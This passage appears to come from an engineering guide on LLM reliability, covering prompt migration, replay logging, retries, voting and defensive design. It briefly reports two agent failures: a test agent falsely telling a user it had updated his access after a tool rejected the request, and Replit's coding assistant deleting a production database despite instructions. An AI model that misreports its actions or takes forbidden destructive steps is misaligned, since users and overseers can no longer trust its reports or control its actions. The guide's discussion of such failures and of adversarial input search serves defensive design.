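| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-5 | 97.0% | 99.4% |

The smallest gap is only four problems. These gaps show how much a new search might gain, but not whether the old prompt is worse than an untuned one.

Lesort and colleagues moved tuned chess prompts between models in 49 combinations and compared the results with a one-sentence starting prompt. Accuracy rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. A prompt tuned for a much weaker model raised accuracy on all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The researchers had chosen the prompts by their scores on the same puzzles, so some of the gains may be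 specific to those puzzles.

Other results on reusing prompts across models are also mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one text follows from another. Prompts tuned for one of eleven models lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 1.4%, though about 90% of individual answers stayed the same. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. The results in *S2LPP* (2025) were more encouraging. Across fourteen models, small and large models tended to perform best with the same prompts, so a small model could be used to choose good prompts for a larger one.

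A company replacing a model needs to know whether its application will get worse. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month and has had to replace its models about once a year. The team tried the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku on newer models, and seven of ten configurations gave more correct answers on both test sets, by margins too large to be plausibly due to chance. They then adapted the prompt to one of these models in five ways, by hand and with optimisers, but no version was clearly better on both sets. The old prompt was good enough to keep, though it may not have been ideal for any of the new models.

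Formatting caused more trouble. Casey and colleagues dropped two OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the required XML, and fixed the same problem in a Qwen model by adding examples. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, also saw format errors when they moved a database search product between older OpenAI models. With unchanged prompts, the share of tests passed fell from 100% on GPT-4-32k to 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Prompts with more explicit rules restored 100% on GPT-4.1. Developers had adjusted both sets of prompts until the tests passed, so neither 100% score shows how well the product would handle new questions. The team seems to have recognised this, as they built a separate set of 110 questions that includes rewordings and less explicit requests.

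A sensible way to migrate to a new model is to try the old prompt first, then fix the output format, and search for a new prompt only if the release test shows a loss or the possible gain is worth the expense.

### What to log

When a user reports a failure, the team needs to be able to send the same request again. This requires a record of:

- the full input, after the program has filled in the template, including tool descriptions, earlier messages and retrieved documents in their original order
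- the exact model version, the time, and any system fingerprint the provider returns
- the settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum output length, and the seed if there is one
- the output, including every tool call and its result

Recording tool results matters because a search may return different pages tomorrow. During a replay, the program can supply the recorded results instead of calling the tools again. The logs contain whatever customers wrote, so the team needs rules about who can read them and how long to keep them.

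### Diagnosing a single failure

If the server is repeatable, the logged request and seed should reproduce the failure exactly. If they don't, something is missing from the log or has changed since. The tester next sends the unchanged request 20 times, with different seeds if the application samples, and then writes ten variants of the user's text and runs each five times.

| Unchanged request | Variants | Diagnosis | Next action |
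|---|---|---|---|
| Fails sometimes | Fail about as often | Random | Measure the rate with more runs. If it is above the limit, change the sampling settings or add a check or retry |
| Fails much more often than the variants | Rarely fail | Tied to one wording | Remove parts of the input until the failure stops, then add the responsible part to other inputs |
| Fails nearly always | Fail nearly always | General | Look for a wrong instruction, missing information or a faulty tool, then test the correction on fresh inputs |
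| Never fails | Never fail | Not reproduced | Check for a model update or missing log data. If there is none, watch for similar failures |

Twenty successful replays don't rule out a random failure. A request that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

Suppose the insurance company's model sends an email about a flooded kitchen to the motor department. It misroutes the unchanged email in all 20 runs, but misroutes the variants in only 3 of 50 runs. All three failures come from the one variant that kept the sentence "I was in the car when my neighbour rang". When the tester deletes this sentence from the original, the model sends the email to the right department.

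To check whether the failure is tied to one wording, the tester adds the sentence to ten other emails about damaged homes. Seven of them go to the motor department, which shows that a passing mention of a car can mislead the model in other emails too, so a rule about neighbours and cars would be too narrow. The team instead corrects the instruction, tests it on new emails that mention cars in passing, and adds the flooded-kitchen email and several of its variants to the fixed set of test cases.

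## Designing an application so that a changed answer does little harm

Even a well-tested application will sometimes give a wrong answer. Its designers can limit the harm by having it try again, compare several answers, check results before acting on them, or leave some decisions to ordinary code or a person. The right choice depends on whether the failure is random, tied to one wording, or general. A tester can find this out by replaying the request.

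### When a retry helps

Two systems can both succeed 90% of the time, even though one has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, whatever the item, and the other always succeeds on 90% of items and always fails on the rest.

| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Eight runs of a randomly chosen item all succeed | 43% | 90% |
| Success with one retry after each failure | 99% | 90% |

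Real agents lie between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, in a test environment called Thinkingbox. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked the final state of the database.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
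|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average but fail in different ways. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, so a retry would often change nothing. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once, so retries could help it a lot. Some of this variation is input sensitivity, because another language model played the customer and could word its replies differently each time.

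One agent can show both patterns. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. In one category of 48 tasks, it succeeded at least once on 26 and all three times on 15. In another category, it failed every attempt at all 18 tasks.

When the same input keeps failing, the application has to change something, such as the wording, the model or the method. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) compared ten plain attempts at programming problems with ten attempts that each began with a rewording. Rewording raised the share of problems solved at least once by 6.5 to 13.7% in relative terms. The models were older, and the figures are for the best of three ways of rewording. The gain is useful only if a test can identify the correct program among the ten.

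An application can retry a failed run only if it detects the failure. In 67% of nearly 80,000 failed Thinkingbox runs, the agent finished normally, changed at least one record, and received no explicit error from its last tool call. An application that retried only after an error message would probably have accepted most of these runs.

Retrying can also repeat the damage. Every Thinkingbox attempt began with a fresh database, but a real retry begins with whatever the first attempt left behind. Of the failed runs, 43% had produced an effect that the task didn't call for. The application should therefore undo or inspect earlier changes before trying again. It can also give each refund a reference number so that the payment system ignores a duplicate.

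### Voting over samples

The application can also sample several answers to the same prompt and return the most common one, a method called self-consistency. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes this vote as an estimate of the model's distribution of answers. With more samples, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, which improves accuracy if that answer is correct and reduces it otherwise.

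For a question with two possible answers, the effect is easy to calculate.

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting among sampled answers on 198 very hard science questions, with 64 samples per question. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but on 57% of the questions it made a correct answer less likely. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but a correct answer became less likely on 66% of the questions. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Both models are small and old, and a stronger model's most common answer would be wrong on fewer questions.

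Even so, voting can raise costs without improving accuracy. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that voting over three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on one benchmark and 2.5 on another. An application can save money by voting only when the first answer looks doubtful. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tested this with small models and used 36 to 79% less computation than voting every time. They estimate that it kept about 98% of the accuracy, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the loss could be much larger.

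A unanimous vote among a model's samples can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement indicates correctness, using 50 samples per question. On hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. Agreement was a positive but weak sign of correctness in every setting, so an agreement threshold that works for one model and task may fail for another.

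### Voting over paraphrases

Sampling one prompt repeatedly averages out random variation but keeps any error caused by the wording. Running several paraphrases can average out part of that error too. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, give a formula for the average of K numerical answers. In simplified form it is

expected squared error = (average bias of the wordings)² + (average random variance of one answer) / K

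Averaging runs across several wordings of a prompt can reduce error more than averaging the same number of runs of one wording, because the wordings' biases may partly cancel. A wording's bias is the error that remains after averaging many runs of it. Suppose a model estimates a repair bill whose true value is £1,000, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of £60. Three wordings have biases of +£60, −£20 and +£50. Averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation to £20, so nine runs of the first wording give a typical error of √(60² + 20²), or £63. Three runs of each wording have an average bias of £30 and give a typical error of √(30² + 20²), or £36. More runs of these three wordings would not reduce the £30 bias.

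Paraphrases can also worsen results if the original wording was unusually good. The researchers showed this with OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten instructions, one for each task.

| Instructions given to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Three paraphrases, choosing the most central movement | 53.2% |
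| One paraphrase sampled four times, choosing the most central movement | 58.0% |

Neither form of voting recovered most of the loss, because all the paraphrases were unfamiliar to the model. About an hour of extra training on reworded instructions removed the loss. This is an extreme case, since chatbots learn from many phrasings. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, but the rest caused a similar loss.

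A small pilot can show which kind of averaging is worth paying for. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran one on a safety test scored by model judges. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, while the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three wordings each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and running everything eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures are for average scores, but an engineer could compare sources of error in individual answers the same way.

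### Asking a different model

A second model may succeed where the first one always fails, but models share many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

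If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% will. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this only to 7.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.3 lowers it to 3.7%. So a more accurate second model may be worth more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

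Their measurements of 15 open models support this. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Majority votes are also less useful when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, so better models won't necessarily make a vote more useful.

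Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so any method that returns one of their answers could reach at most 94.8%. Getting close to such a limit is also hard. On an easier mix of tasks with 15 models, a perfect choice for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, which are programs that choose a model based on the question, and the best gained about half a percentage point on the questions held back for testing.

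A designer who adds a second model should count how many answers it corrects and how many it makes wrong, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does. In that paper, overrides by another model could improve a weak model, but the comparisons did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

### Fewer ways for wording to matter

An application can remove some differences between inputs before sending them to the model. Code can delete repeated spaces, write all dates in one format and put a customer's details in a fixed order. If two emails become the same text, their original differences can no longer affect the answer. The code must not change meaningful formatting, such as the indentation in a Python program.

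Wording is harder to standardise. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reviews work in which a small model rewrote users' questions for the main model, which improved accuracy on several kinds of question. But rewriting adds a step to every request and may change what the user asked. The application should keep the original question so that a later step can check the answer against it.

An application can restrict a model's output with a schema, a fixed description of the fields and values that the program will accept. The insurance company from the earlier examples could accept only one of twelve department names and either "urgent" or "not urgent". The model could then word its explanation differently each time without affecting where the email goes. Joshi and colleagues recommend this kind of design because extracted answers are often much more stable than the full text.

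A schema catches malformed answers, but it accepts a wrong answer that is still a valid value, such as the wrong department. In Thinkingbox, 78% of failed runs left a wrong value in at least one field.

Ordinary code should do work that has an exact rule, such as adding up a bill or checking a deadline. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. The model can still read a customer's email and identify the invoice, and the code can then calculate the refund.

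### Checking, asking and undoing

In one Thinkingbox run, an employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to make changes. The agent requested the new access, but the tool rejected the request because the employee already had an account. The agent told him it had updated his access anyway. Code that checked his access level in the system before the message was sent would have caught the error, however the agent worded its reply.

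Some errors have no such test. One option is to run several wordings of the prompt and have a person decide when the answers disagree. Suppose the insurance company does this with 1,000 emails, and the wordings disagree on 50. Suppose also that without review the application would misroute 40 emails, 25 of which are among those 50. A careful reviewer can then correct 25 errors by reading 5% of the mail. The other 15 emails still go to the wrong department because all the wordings give the same wrong answer.

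Asking a model opposite questions can expose some of those shared errors. If a model agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, at least one answer is wrong, and the application can detect this without knowing which. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models this way. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found such contradictions in 30 to 78% of the cases where both models accepted a false claim. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were as consistent as correct answers would be and the check could not tell them apart.

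The amount of checking should depend on what happens after a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Making an action reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. An application can save a reply as a draft, hold a payment for an hour or move a file to an archive instead of deleting it. It can require approval for every action that nobody can undo.

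### Applications with many steps

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, all of them succeed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For all 20 to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Recovering from errors improves these odds considerably. The figures in the table are for an application that retries a failed step once and has checks that never reject a good result.

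| Recovery | Success per step | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Check catches half of failures | 97.4% | 59% |
| Check catches 80% of failures | 98.8% | 79% |
| Check catches 80%, but the retry always fails too | 95% | 36% |

Agents often do not recover when a step fails. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues classified an average of 80% of failed Thinkingbox runs as involving a tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not correct. This may overstate the role of such errors, because this category took priority when a run also had other problems.

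Real steps are not independent either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but all 20 steps succeed on 48% of tasks, instead of the 36% expected if steps were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks.

Early mistakes do more harm when later steps build on them. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record in step 2, it may carry out the next 18 steps perfectly on the wrong account. A single different token can cause this, because it may change a search term and so every result the agent reads afterwards. A check that compares each step only with the one before would miss the mistake. The application can catch it by comparing the record with the customer's original request before the agent changes anything. It can also save confirmed results so that a retry doesn't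 have to start from the beginning.

An engineer can find where two runs diverged by looking for the first token that differs, a measure that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses. That token is a good place to start, although an early difference may be harmless.

### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency as the average across tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. By this measure, the system that fails at random 10% of the time scores 0.64, and the one that always fails on the same items scores 1.

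Most of the 15 models were only modestly consistent, and the newest did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. An overall reliability score, which also includes robustness and calibrated confidence, improved moderately on customer service tasks over two years of model releases, but hardly at all on general research tasks.

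In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. The share of tasks on which its scores varied also changed between sets of runs. It was 25% in this set and 46% in a separate set that used the same configuration on 50 of the same tasks.

For the best agents on short, structured tasks, rewording now seems to matter less than variation between runs, as GPT-5.5's airline results suggested. But the Thinkingbox results, which combine both kinds of variation, suggest that agents are still far from dependable on longer business tasks.

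### Can a prompt come with a guarantee?

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that prompts, unlike programs, have no defined meaning. If a Java program doesn't behave as the 892-page Java Language Specification requires, the fault is in the tools and someone can fix it. A disappointing answer to a prompt breaks no such rule, and the only way to learn the properties of generated code is to inspect or test it.

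According to the essay, prompts with a defined meaning would resemble a programming language and lose much of their appeal. The model would also need an outside tool, perhaps the proof checker Lean, to confirm that its output followed the definition. The essay suggests the result might be a slow, expensive compiler that sometimes fails.

The argument is convincing about prompts, but an application can still guarantee some things about its outputs. Suppose a model has to sort a list of names. A short program can check that the result is in alphabetical order and contains exactly the same names as the original. Any result that passes is correct, however the user worded the request and however many attempts the model needed. An application that returns only results that pass will never return a wrongly sorted list, though it may fail to return a list at all.

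Formal verification extends this to harder problems. Someone writes a precise statement of what a program must do, the model writes the program and a proof that it meets the statement, and a proof checker examines every step. A small change in the prompt may produce a different program or a failed proof, but the checker rejects invalid proofs, so occasional failures are tolerable if the user can wait for another attempt.

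The hard part is then stating what makes an answer correct. If the check for the sorted list required only alphabetical order, an empty list would pass. For many tasks, such as writing a sympathetic reply to a customer whose house has flooded, nobody can state in full what a correct answer is. Even then, a designer can often guarantee something narrower. Code that blocks any payment above £200 works whatever the model writes, provided the model has no other way to make a payment.

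### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

All the success rates in this section describe ordinary inputs or accidental changes. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate attacks from their tests. An attacker will look for the inputs on which the application does worst, and an average gives little information about those. In the older test of separator characters, for example, GPT-4o's worst score was less than half its average.

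Rare failures are also much easier to find on purpose than by accident. Suppose one in 1,000 inputs of some kind makes an application approve a false claim. An honest customer will probably never send an input that does this. Someone who tries 1,000 inputs of that kind, each with an independent chance of success, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and after 5,000 the chance is over 99%. They can then reuse the input or share it. Joshi and colleagues note that deterministic inference lets people reliably reproduce an exploit once it has been discovered.

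A release test on random emails therefore gives no bound on this risk, even if all 300 pass. Voting and rewording may slow the search, but the person can keep looking for an input that defeats the whole procedure. Limiting attempts also helps, though not against someone with many accounts.

The safest assumption is that someone will eventually make the model produce any output the application accepts. If the model can only choose one of twelve departments, the worst it can do is send an email to the wrong one. If it can also pay claims, the payment system needs limits that no email can change, such as requiring a person to approve any payment above a set amount.
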